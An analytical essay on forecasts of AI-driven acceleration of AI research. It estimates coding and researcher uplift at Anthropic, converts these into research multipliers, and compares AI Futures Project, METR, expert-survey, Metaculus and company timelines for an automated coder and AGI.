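U is researcher uplift, g is coding uplift, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, which measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ is low, more of one is nearly useless without more of the other. As σ approaches 1, this formula becomes the simpler one.

| σ | Coding uplift that fits eight times the code | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
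|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 2.80 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 70% | 2.86 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The last column barely changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers switch to other work as coding gets faster. They then produce eight times the code only if coding becomes extremely fast, which leaves them a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce eight times the code.

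The offset is this close partly by luck. A small change in σ affects the estimate in proportion to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M is about 7.4, close to eight. If Anthropic's code output keeps growing, the estimate will depend more and more on σ.

Very low values of σ don't fit the data. If code were worthless without a matching amount of other work, even instant coding would only double the amount of code, because researchers would have twice as much time for the other work. A σ of 0.3 fits the data only if coding is about 114 times as fast as before and takes up 3.5% of researchers' time, which Kwa finds implausible.

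All of this assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before AI. If lines are now less useful, the uplift is smaller, but it falls more slowly than the amount of useful code because it is the square root of that code's growth. Kwa's rough correction for wordiness, a factor of 1.83, lowers the uplift from 2.8 to 2.1. The uplift would also be 2.1 if half of Anthropic's lines were worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, since useful output would then be 4.4 times the old level. It would be below 2 only if useful code had grown less than fourfold.

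Kwa doubts that the extra code is worthless, since people choose to spend time on it. If AI makes someone 25 times as fast at a task, and they choose that task over writing ordinary code by hand, then work that would have taken an hour without AI should be worth at least a 25th of an hour of ordinary coding. But this argument assumes that people divide their time sensibly, and Kwa concedes that they may write code with AI partly because it is fun.

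AI probably speeds up routine coding more than high-stakes coding, where mistakes have serious consequences. In one of Kwa's cases, routine coding becomes 23 times as fast and high-stakes coding only 2.8 times as fast. Under assumptions like these, researcher uplift is 2.3 to 2.7, or 1.8 to 2.1 after the correction for wordiness. His central estimate is about 2.5.

Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thought Kwa was inferring too much from a single measure. In Rush's example, AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value. Useful code would then have grown about 2.7-fold, which implies an uplift of 1.6.

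These estimates count only AI's help with code. If AI also makes other work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's basic figure rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold increase in output, which would be consistent with eight times as much code if AI had also made their other work twice as fast.

### From researcher uplift to the research multiplier

For the next step, Kwa uses a rule from Ryan Greenblatt:

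research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here means how fast researchers work. The research multiplier holds compute fixed, so only labour affects it. A researcher uplift of 2.83 gives a multiplier of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8, on software progress.

The coding uplift required for a given multiplier is that multiplier raised to the power 1/0.55. The last column of the table assumes that AI helps only with code, that coding used to take half of researchers' time, and that σ is 1. Under these assumptions, the amount of code grows by the same factor as coding uplift.

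| Multiplier on software progress | Researcher uplift needed | Coding uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 12 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 54 |
| 5 (3 on all AI progress) | 19 | 350 |

The bottom row uses the earlier assumption that software makes up half of normal progress. Tripling the pace of all AI progress takes more than twice the researcher uplift needed to triple the pace of software progress alone.

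Kokotajlo and Lifland had reached almost the same exponent in 2025. They reasoned that people working 30 times as fast would have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own time. From informal polls, they guessed that a tenfold cut in compute would slow research to 40% of its pace, and a 30-fold cut to 22%. Research would then go about 6.6 times as fast (30 × 0.22), while Greenblatt's rule gives 6.5.

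The agreement isn't strong evidence, because the 40% was an adjusted guess. Six AI safety researchers had given a median of 60%, and Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered it because AI companies depend more on compute. With 60%, the exponent on labour would be about 0.78, and tripling software progress would need a researcher uplift of only 4.1.

The rule also gives a lower multiplier for a superhuman coder than the 2025 forecasts did. Lifland's median was 8.5 (80% interval 2.5 to 40) and Jurkovic's was 5.5 (2 to 20). If coding became 100 times as fast and nothing else changed, researcher uplift would be 10 and the software multiplier would be 3.5. To reach 5.5, the superhuman coder would also have to make all other research work about five times as fast. Reaching 8.5 would require making that work 24 times as fast, which is a lot to expect of an AI defined by its coding.

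Kokotajlo and Lifland reached their own guess of 5 by multiplying their estimates of how much better a company with almost unlimited coding labour could use its chips. It could concentrate them on the most valuable project (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste fewer experiments (1.2 to 2) and learn more from each one (1.1 to 1.5). Copies of one AI might share the same blind spots, which would reduce the gain (0.8 to 1). The product is about 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

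Some of these gains could be real yet missing from Greenblatt's rule. But when Kokotajlo and Lifland extended the list to a superhuman AI researcher, they got a multiplier of 417. They found this too high and instead used 25, a figure based mainly on surveys. Such lists therefore seem to overestimate the speed-up, and 3.5 to 5 is easier to defend for a superhuman coder than 8.5.

### Which threshold comes first

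The AI Futures Project associates the automated coder with a coding uplift of 20 to 32. If AI helped only with coding, that uplift would multiply software progress by 2.3 to 2.6, so the automated coder would arrive before even software progress had sped up threefold.

The order could reverse if AI also speeds up work other than coding. With a coding uplift of 20, software progress triples once AI makes this other work 2.7 times as fast, and with an uplift of 32, 1.7 times is enough. Tripling all AI progress at those uplifts would require AI to make the other work 17 or 11 times as fast, respectively.

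The elasticity σ hardly affects the estimate of today's researcher uplift, but it greatly affects how much coding uplift is needed to triple software progress. At a σ of 0.5, coding alone could never triple it, because even instant coding gives a researcher uplift of at most 4. At 0.7, tripling it would take a coding uplift of about 2,300. At 2, it would take only 14, and software progress would triple before the automated coder arrived.

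Evidence conflicts on how much AI helps with other work. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". In August, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tests of research taste by P-Zero Research, a new organisation. But the tests used only tasks with checkable answers, and much of a researcher's judgement concerns questions without them.

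If Anthropic's staff are roughly right about their own productivity, AI seems close to making work other than coding 2.7 times as fast. A threefold multiplier on software could therefore arrive within months before or after the automated coder. A threefold multiplier on all AI progress should come clearly later, because it would require AI to make everything except coding 11 to 17 times as fast, and an AI that could do that would be doing most of the research itself.

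### Anthropic's doubling test

Anthropic uses a similar threshold, checking whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the overall pace of the company's AI progress. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report published with the model), Anthropic judged that it was "well short of" that point.

By Greenblatt's rule, doubling the pace of software progress requires a researcher uplift of 3.5. Kwa points out that this would mean automating more than 90% of coding, and he thought Anthropic could reach it within about a year. But he takes "overall pace" to mean research speed. If it also includes the growth of training compute, the pace of software progress would have to triple for the overall pace to double, which would require an uplift of 7.4.

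Kwa also warns that research could speed up a great deal before the test registers it, because the test excludes gains from extra chips. Suppose compute grows eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5. The rule gives 8^0.45 × 3.5^0.55, or 5.1 times the research speed, but AI's help contributes a factor of only 2. Progress would speed up by less than five times, because some of the extra effort would offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

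METR found in November that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast, mostly because of AI. This suggests that the company may have come much closer to the threshold.

This finding is hard to reconcile with Kwa's estimate. It implies a 2.8-fold speed-up of software, which by Greenblatt's rule requires a researcher uplift of 6.5. Even if AI caused only two thirds of the extra speed, the uplift would have to be about 4, which is the figure Anthropic's staff reported and is well above Kwa's 2.5. Either METR's figure is too high or AI helps research more than the rule and Kwa's estimate imply.

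### Extrapolating coding uplift

The AI Futures Project used to set the requirement for an automated coder using only time horizons. In August 2026 it added two other methods to make its forecast depend less on the required horizon and the choice of curve. It prefers the one based on coding uplift. The simplest version of that method assumes that uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, grows exponentially.

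Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or 4.2, doublings and so 21 months. If the count starts in August 2026, the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

Each of the three inputs rests partly on judgement. For today's uplift, Kokotajlo treated the 1.04 from METR's second trial as roughly a lower bound. Besides the staff surveys, he considered a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI makes research labour overall 1.7 times as productive. He lengthened the surveys' doubling time from about 3.5 months to five, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt had the impression that growth was slower. The full AI Futures Model puts the automated coder at an uplift of 32. Kokotajlo lowered this to 20 because a company can hand AI a task even if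 AI does it less efficiently than a person.

The table shows what happens with other values.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift for automated coder | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Apr 2030 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | Nov 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | Sep 2028 |
| 1.04 | 3.5 months | 32 | Jun 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | Sep 2027 |
| 8 | 5 months | 20 | Mar 2027 |

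The threshold affects the date least, which is the method's main advantage. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months, whereas plausible time-horizon requirements differ by a factor of thousands.

Its weakness is the estimate of today's uplift, especially when AI's benefit is small. The difference between METR's results of 1.04 and 1.22 is well within the statistical error, but choosing one over the other moves the date by a year because a benefit of 0.22 is more than five times a benefit of 0.04. The 1.04 is also out of date. If it describes November 2025, the benefit had nine more months to grow before August 2026, so the date in the second row should be nine months earlier.

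The last row uses Kwa's basic calculation as it stands, with eight times the code and an unchanged share of time spent coding. Kwa's and Kokotajlo's starting estimates differ widely. Kokotajlo's coding uplift of 2 would give a researcher uplift of only 1.4 from help with code, compared with Kwa's central estimate of 2.5. If Kwa were right and the benefit doubled every five months, the automated coder would arrive in early 2027, so this disagreement should be resolved soon.

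In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa predicted that estimates of uplift could give much tighter ranges than time horizons. So far he is partly right, since the dates in the table span three years, compared with two decades for the disputed time-horizon setting. But the table leaves out doubling times longer than five months, which the surveys behind that figure can't rule out.

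In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI approaches the point where it can do all coding tasks, because the S-shaped curve for AI's share of those tasks has a ceiling above 100%. Kokotajlo's median with this method was October 2027, seven months earlier than the hand calculation, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031. These dates come from the model's website, as quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's update.

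Another reader questioned whether uplift can show when a company would give up its programmers, because if AI multiplies what programmers do, a company without them has nothing to multiply, however large the uplift. Someone replied that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a reasonable measure of how much human work remains.

The arithmetic partly supports the reply. An uplift of 20 means that people spend at most 5% of the time they used to spend on each piece of work. But that remaining time could go to the planning and checking that make the rest of the work useful. Programmers might then exceed an uplift of 32 while a company without them still made no progress. It would be better evidence if people who can't code produced working software with AI, which the first reader suggested measuring.

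The same curve gives rough dates for faster research. If AI helps only with code, coding uplift reaches 54, enough to triple software progress, in January 2029, and 350, enough to triple all AI progress, in February 2030. If AI has made other work 2.7 times as fast by May 2028, software progress triples that month, when the automated coder arrives. The later dates deserve little weight, because once AI does all the coding, further uplift depends on how many copies a company can afford to run.

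### The revenue method and the agreement of all three

The remaining method starts from the revenue of the leading AI developer. The AI Futures Project found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its forecasters guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder, and extrapolate the relationship to that revenue. Because they tie revenue to capability instead of time, a slowdown in data-centre construction or faster AI research would also change the forecast date.

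At the index's current pace of about 15 points a year, revenue would grow tenfold a year. The forecasters expect slower growth and use median rates of 5- to 7-fold a year. If the required revenue is ten times the guess, the date comes 12 months later at the historical tenfold rate, 14 months later at 7-fold growth and 17 months later at 5-fold.

Nobody has a good way to check that guess. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers. One reader of the update objected that much of the revenue in 2026 came from trial projects and from deals in which suppliers finance their customers, so revenue could keep rising while capability stood still. Another noted that competition could hold revenue down while capability rose. Revenue is easier to observe than coding uplift, but of the three measures it has the weakest link to the automated coder.

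Despite these differences, Kokotajlo got nearly the same date for the automated coder from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. He said he had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and he became slightly more confident in his forecast.

There are reasons to discount the agreement. Kokotajlo's median was already mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's April update, before the group added uplift and revenue. His uplift inputs then gave May 2028 in the simple calculation. Other defensible inputs would have given dates from 2027 to 2030, so a forecaster with a date in mind could unknowingly choose inputs that produced it. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before he chose his inputs.

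All three methods also rely on the same model to produce their dates. Each method estimates only how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and the model converts that amount into a date using the same assumptions about chips, staff and software progress. If those assumptions are too optimistic, all three dates will be too early, even if they agree.

The methods' data are more independent. METR's timed tasks, surveys of Anthropic's staff, and company accounts share few sources of error and could have pointed to very different dates. The agreement would be strong evidence only if a different forecaster chose the inputs for each method without knowing the others' results or Kokotajlo's median.

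## What experts, superforecasters and prediction platforms say

Kokotajlo got his three similar dates from one model, with inputs he chose himself. Forecasts by people who don't share his model are a more independent check on those dates. Several groups have published such forecasts, with dates from 2027 to 2050, but often for different events.

### The 2025 pilot survey

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published the survey that most closely addresses a threefold speed-up of AI research. METR calls it a pilot. It covered 10 superforecasters and 8 experts who had done technical AI research or had experience forecasting AI progress. The superforecasters had ranked in the top 2% of a tournament run for US intelligence agencies or had been very accurate on a public forecasting site.

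The experts' median probability of a threefold acceleration before 2029 was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Neither group thought growth in physical computing power was likely to speed up much. They thought a sudden acceleration was most likely in post-training, the work developers do on a model after its main training run.

METR also asked how these probabilities would change if AI passed various tests. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. The gap between the groups would shrink from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters would raise their estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that "forecasters' estimates" rose to 18%, which obscures how little the experts changed theirs.

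Bayes' rule helps to interpret these numbers. For one consistent forecaster,

P(acceleration if AI passes) / P(acceleration) = P(AI passes if acceleration) / P(AI passes)

For the superforecasters' medians, the left side is 18/8, or 2.25. Since no probability can exceed 1, a forecaster who held both medians must give AI at most a 44% chance of passing. For the experts the ratio is almost exactly 1, so either they already expected AI to pass or they thought passing would be weak evidence about whether research accelerates. We can't tell which from the medians, and a group's two medians may come from different people.

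High scores on RE-Bench, the set of day-long research tasks, would have changed forecasts little in either group, because many participants already expected AI to beat people on it by 2027. One participant gave at least a 50% chance of a score of 1.4, about the average of the best human scores, but suspected that developers would train for the test, perhaps without meaning to. Another thought RE-Bench did not measure the novelty and open-ended planning that would accelerate research.

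The groups disagreed more about a third test. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the pilot's experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical, even under that condition.

With eight experts, the median lies halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, so one person changing their mind could move it a lot. METR reports that participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, and that some participants seem to have understood the acceleration differently. It also warns that its experts do not represent AI experts in general. The pilot therefore can't show that experts as a group consider an acceleration more likely than superforecasters do, and the half-point change in the experts' median means nothing. The pilot is more useful for showing what evidence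 people say would persuade them. By November 2026, AI had not clearly met the month-long condition, because its successes on long projects had mostly been in easily checked programming rather than open-ended research.

### A larger panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a three-year panel with over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In April and May 2026, it asked them when AI would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median dates of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

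This is a much lower bar than superhuman coding. Lifland requires an 80% horizon of ten work-years, which is 2,500 times as long as eight hours, and Jurkovic requires 1.5 work-months, which is about 30 times as long.

The experts' date is also hard to reconcile with their other answers. When the survey began, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's long-run trend. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 more doublings, but the experts allowed at least three years for them. Together, the two medians imply that growth would slow at least fourfold as soon as 2026 ended.

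Some experts may have expected such a slowdown, and the medians could again come from different people. But the survey doesn't identify an event around the end of 2026 that would cause a slowdown. Shortly before the survey closed, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. From there, even METR's slowest trend reaches eight hours in February 2027. The superforecasters' forecast of 2028 is easier to defend because it requires a milder slowdown.

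The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). To qualify, a commercially available AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

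News reports can easily omit that these forecasts are conditional. Multiplying the experts' medians gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median in the late 2050s.

A superhuman coder could arrive long before this, since it doesn't need to be good at law, accounting or managing people. The answer also depends on whether panelists agree, and they might take years to recognise AGI or argue about the definition. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* criticised the framing of an earlier question that asked forecasters to predict the panel's later judgement, and the Institute revised its report.

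### Metaculus

*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, asks for the date when someone will build, test and announce a general AI. In October 2025 the median forecast was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. The forecast was September 2032 in March 2026, according to a copy of the question saved by Longterm Wiki, and October 2032 in late July, according to Metaculus's list.

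Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question and reproduces its criteria. One unified system must meet all of them, including a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio in which judges try to find out whether they are talking to a machine. A superhuman coder might fail that test because it is bad at imitating a person. An AI could also pass every test and still be too slow or expensive to replace a company's programmers. The Metaculus date is therefore a forecast of when one system will have a broad range of abilities, including coding.

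### FutureSearch and Greenblatt

In April 2025, Schwarz gave FutureSearch's all-things-considered median for the arrival of the superhuman coder as November 2033, with an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050. FutureSearch's model produced a date of January 2032, which FutureSearch then moved later because any model leaves things out.

Its best argument was that training examples are scarce for work that takes people months to do or judge. The agents' success on long programming projects in 2026 weakens this argument where a program can check the work, but not for vaguer work.

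In his spring 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave a 30% chance that AI would reach "AI R&D parity" by the end of 2028, the point at which a leading company would lose less by firing everyone who works on AI research than by going back to the AI of 2020. His median was early 2031. Ajeya Cotra, who proposed this kind of threshold, had a median of early 2030. For full automation, where firing those people would slow progress by only about 5%, Greenblatt gave about 26% by the end of 2028, up from around 15%.

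Greenblatt's increase came largely from his own trials of AI agents, which suggested that their time horizon on easily checked software work was about 20 times METR's figure. He had expected about 4 times. He also expected companies to use much more training compute in 2026. However, he thought most AI research was either expensive to check or dependent on judgement, where AI was still weak. He called his numbers unstable and said they had moved noticeably in the previous week.

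In a later interview on the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, Ryan Greenblatt explained why AI research might nevertheless suit AI unusually well. Companies can have a model practise by training small models repeatedly. It can measure partial progress towards a goal, which is rarely possible in a mathematical proof, and separate improvements can usually be combined. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that the most valuable ideas are new ways of thinking about a problem, which are much harder to practise, and that the easy discoveries will run out. Greenblatt replied that the big ideas in machine learning are simple compared with those in mathematics. He thought AI mainly lacked a good researcher's feel for the details of experiments. He said that it could already match mediocre researchers, but that such researchers don't help much.

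Greenblatt expects full automation around 2030 or 2031, followed by four or five years' worth of progress in a single year. That would be fast enough for a threefold acceleration, but probably too late for the pilot's question, whose two-year period must end before 2029. Someone who fully agreed with Greenblatt could therefore give that question a probability well below 26%.

### What the companies expect

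The companies' dates are earlier. OpenAI aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic expected "powerful AI", its term for something close to AGI, by early 2027, which Greenblatt (2025) considered unlikely. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI will be able to train a more powerful successor without human involvement at 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

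A target such as OpenAI's is weaker evidence than a forecast, because a company may choose an ambitious date to motivate staff or attract investors. But the companies can see their unreleased models and records of how much AI helps their researchers, and they can move staff and chips towards the goal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the most informative data on AI's role in research belong to the companies, and that their researchers have incentives to emphasise AI's contribution. The companies' forecasts deserve some extra weight because of this private data, though outsiders can't tell how much.

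Some academics take similar dates seriously. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation if past returns to research continued and nothing else slowed it.

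They mention familiar obstacles such as diminishing returns and limited compute, and add that a long training run can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. They have no direct evidence on how much this would slow progress, so the 18 months is better read as what could happen without bottlenecks than as a forecast.

### The case for slower progress

Ramez Naam's best argument is about reliability. He finds that AI's 80% horizon on OpenAI's real research work is growing slowly, and a company can't dismiss its programmers if it needs them to catch frequent mistakes. This is a good reason to expect the automated coder later than a 50% horizon suggests, but a weaker reason to doubt a large research multiplier, since people can keep catching mistakes while AI does most of the work.

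Toby Ord's best argument is that companies can't afford to repeat their enormous increase in reinforcement learning, so forecasters who extend the trend since 2024 may be assuming too much growth. The argument doesn't establish when the slowdown would begin, and the results reported for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed no sign of it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks are unreliable on problems unlike their training examples, and that making them bigger won't fix this. Research consists largely of such problems. The objection applies less to coding, because companies can generate huge numbers of programming exercises and check the answers automatically. Marcus could therefore be right about research judgement even if AI reaches both coding thresholds soon.

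### Lining up the thresholds

| Event | Forecast | Compared with a superhuman coder |
|---|---|---|
| 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 (experts), 2028 (superforecasters), Forecasting Research Institute | Much easier |
| Superhuman coder | 2033, FutureSearch | The same |
| AI R&D parity | Early 2031, Greenblatt | Includes research judgement, but needs no 30-fold speed |
| AI able to build its successor alone | 60% by end of 2028, Clark | Includes research judgement, but sets no speed or cost |
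| Automated AI researcher | March 2028, OpenAI's target | Includes research judgement |
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters), METR | Measures the pace of progress, whatever the cause |
| General AI system | October 2032, Metaculus | Much broader |
| AGI | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100, Forecasting Research Institute | Broader still, and must be on sale |

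Some of the apparent disagreement between forecasts disappears when the events they predict are compared. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists Clark's 60% next to the pilot's 8–20% as evidence for acceleration. The two are compatible because an AI able to build its successor could appear in late 2028, too late to count in the pilot's two-year period.

Clark and Greenblatt disagree more directly. Clark gives a 60% chance that AI will do AI research without people by the end of 2028, and Greenblatt gives 26%. Part of the gap may come from wording, since an AI that could build a better successor at half the speed of human researchers would meet Clark's definition but not Greenblatt's. But that difference seems too small to explain the whole gap, especially as Clark expects AI to keep improving quickly.

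The largest factual disagreement is about general ability. Greenblatt's median for AI that can beat people at any job is around 2033, while the panel's experts give 2050 for AGI. The panel's AGI is, if anything, easier to achieve, so different definitions can't explain the 17-year gap. Greenblatt expects automated research to produce general ability quickly, usually within about a year. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, some participants thought this was obvious, while others thought AI would need expensive new data for each field. This dispute greatly affects forecasts of AGI but hardly changes those for a superhuman coder.

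The forecasts also differ in their assumptions about policy. Greenblatt mostly ignores aggressive government action to slow AI, whereas Metaculus forecasters predict when the event will actually happen, including any delay from such action.

Forecasters can disagree about whether an event has already happened. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". In October, FutureSearch (2026) gave only a 43% chance that this met the definition in its forecasting question, mainly because the question required the system to be "autonomous".

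### What judgement adds to the models

People can account for things a model leaves out, such as a likely change in the law or a weakness they noticed while using AI. Greenblatt's trials, for example, gave him evidence that METR's chart didn't contain. Conditional questions like the pilot's can also show what would change a forecaster's mind, which a single date can't.

A large panel adds less than its size suggests. Averaging removes the errors that forecasters make independently, but leaves the errors they share. If n forecasters have equally large errors, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

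n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Assuming, for illustration, a correlation of 0.5 between forecasters' errors, eight forecasters provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and 300 provide as much as 2.0. A big survey is much more useful than a small one for learning what experts believe, but if they have all formed their views from METR's chart, it is hardly more useful for checking whether the chart is misleading.

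A panel's median also leaves out much of its uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The combined standard deviation is therefore about 1.4 times that of a typical expert's own forecast.

Forecasters who give similar numbers can also hold different beliefs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panelists thought company valuations were high because of a bubble, and others because AI agents would soon earn a lot of money. The two groups would react in opposite ways to a fall in share prices, even if their forecasts had been identical beforehand.

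New data may not settle the disagreement over how fast AI will progress. Toner and colleagues found that people who expected fast progress and people who expected slow progress could both explain away contrary evidence. When AI struggles with a task, those who expect fast progress can see a flaw that better software will soon fix, rather than a lasting bottleneck. When AI automates more of the research, those who expect slow progress can answer that it has only finished the easy part. Evidence on the hardest work, such as setting a research programme, may not appear until shortly before AI can do all of it.

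Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether researchers keep finding new kinds of work that only humans can do as AI takes over their old tasks. A company would also have to check whether its progress was speeding up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that more automation may be needed just to maintain the present pace.

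## How the dates have moved, and how wide the range should be

Until the automated coder arrives and forecasts of it can be scored, readers can compare a forecaster's stated range with how far the forecaster's median moves between updates. The AI Futures Project has revised its dates often enough since April 2025 to make that comparison useful, and the dates for parts of its *AI 2027* scenario have already passed.

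### The published dates

The first table gives Lifland and Jurkovic's forecasts of when a superhuman coder will arrive. An all-things-considered forecast is the forecaster's final judgement after adjusting a model's output for whatever the model leaves out.

| Superhuman coder | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025, Lifland, time-horizon model | Aug 2027 | 2025 to 2039 |
| Apr 2025, Lifland, benchmarks-and-gaps model | Dec 2028 | 2025 to after 2050 |
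| Apr 2025, Lifland, all things considered | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Apr 2025, Jurkovic, time-horizon model | 2027 | 2025 to 2033 |
| Apr 2025, Jurkovic, benchmarks-and-gaps model | 2027 | 2025 to 2044 |
| Apr 2025, Jurkovic, all things considered | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| May 2025, Lifland, time-horizon model | Feb 2029 | 2026 to 2052 |
| May 2025, Lifland, benchmarks-and-gaps model | Mar 2030 | 2026 to 2095 |

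Forecasts from December 2025 onward are for the automated coder, a somewhat easier threshold. The August 2026 figures come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

| Automated coder | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 2025, Lifland, model | late 2030 | late end 2062 |
| Dec 2025, Lifland, all things considered | mid-2032 | mid-2027 to 2085 |
| Dec 2025, Kokotajlo | late 2029 | – |
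| Apr 2026, Lifland | mid-2030 | – |
| Apr 2026, Kokotajlo | mid-2028 | – |
| Aug 2026, Lifland, all things considered | Jan 2030 | Jun 2027 to Oct 2070 |
| Aug 2026, Halstead, all things considered | Jan 2029 | Jan 2027 to Jan 2050 |
| Aug 2026, Kokotajlo, all things considered | Nov 2027 | Jan 2027 to Apr 2030 |

The December post, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, gives Lifland's median as 2032.5, but the April 2026 update describes that same December median as "early 2032". The original number is the better guide, so his April revision was about two years rather than the year and a half that the update implies.

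The newest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November and uses a third milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which can replace a company's researchers as well as its programmers. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now think this will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. In August, Kokotajlo had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. An AI that replaces researchers must be able to do their coding too, so the new forecasts imply a median for the automated coder no later than 2027.

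### What caused each revision

Both revisions in 2025 came mainly from changes to the forecasting models. In May, about five weeks after publication, Lifland's corrections moved one model's forecast 18 months later and the other's 15 months later, without any new AI results. In December, the team attributed only 0.6 years of the nearly five-year delay to new evidence.

New data moved the dates much more in April 2026. The AI Futures Project switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but he lowered that to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

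By a rough calculation, about three quarters of the move to an earlier date came from the measured trend and a quarter from Kokotajlo's judgement of what the trend meant. Starting from an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours, it takes 12 doublings to reach three work-years. Saving 1.5 months on each doubling brings the date forward by 18 months. Cutting the required horizon to one work-year removes 1.6 doublings, or another six months. Both savings are smaller in Kokotajlo's model, where doublings get faster anyway.

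By August the medians had moved about half a year earlier again, and the causes are harder to separate. The forecasters had added methods based on coding uplift and revenue, and Kokotajlo moved his forecast one more month earlier because of how well *AI 2027* was holding up. The forecasters had also decided to assume no deliberate slowdown, so anyone who had previously allowed for one would now give an earlier date even if their views about AI hadn't changed.

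The November revision was a response to METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues use a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone, which corresponds to 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. Even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three in August, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

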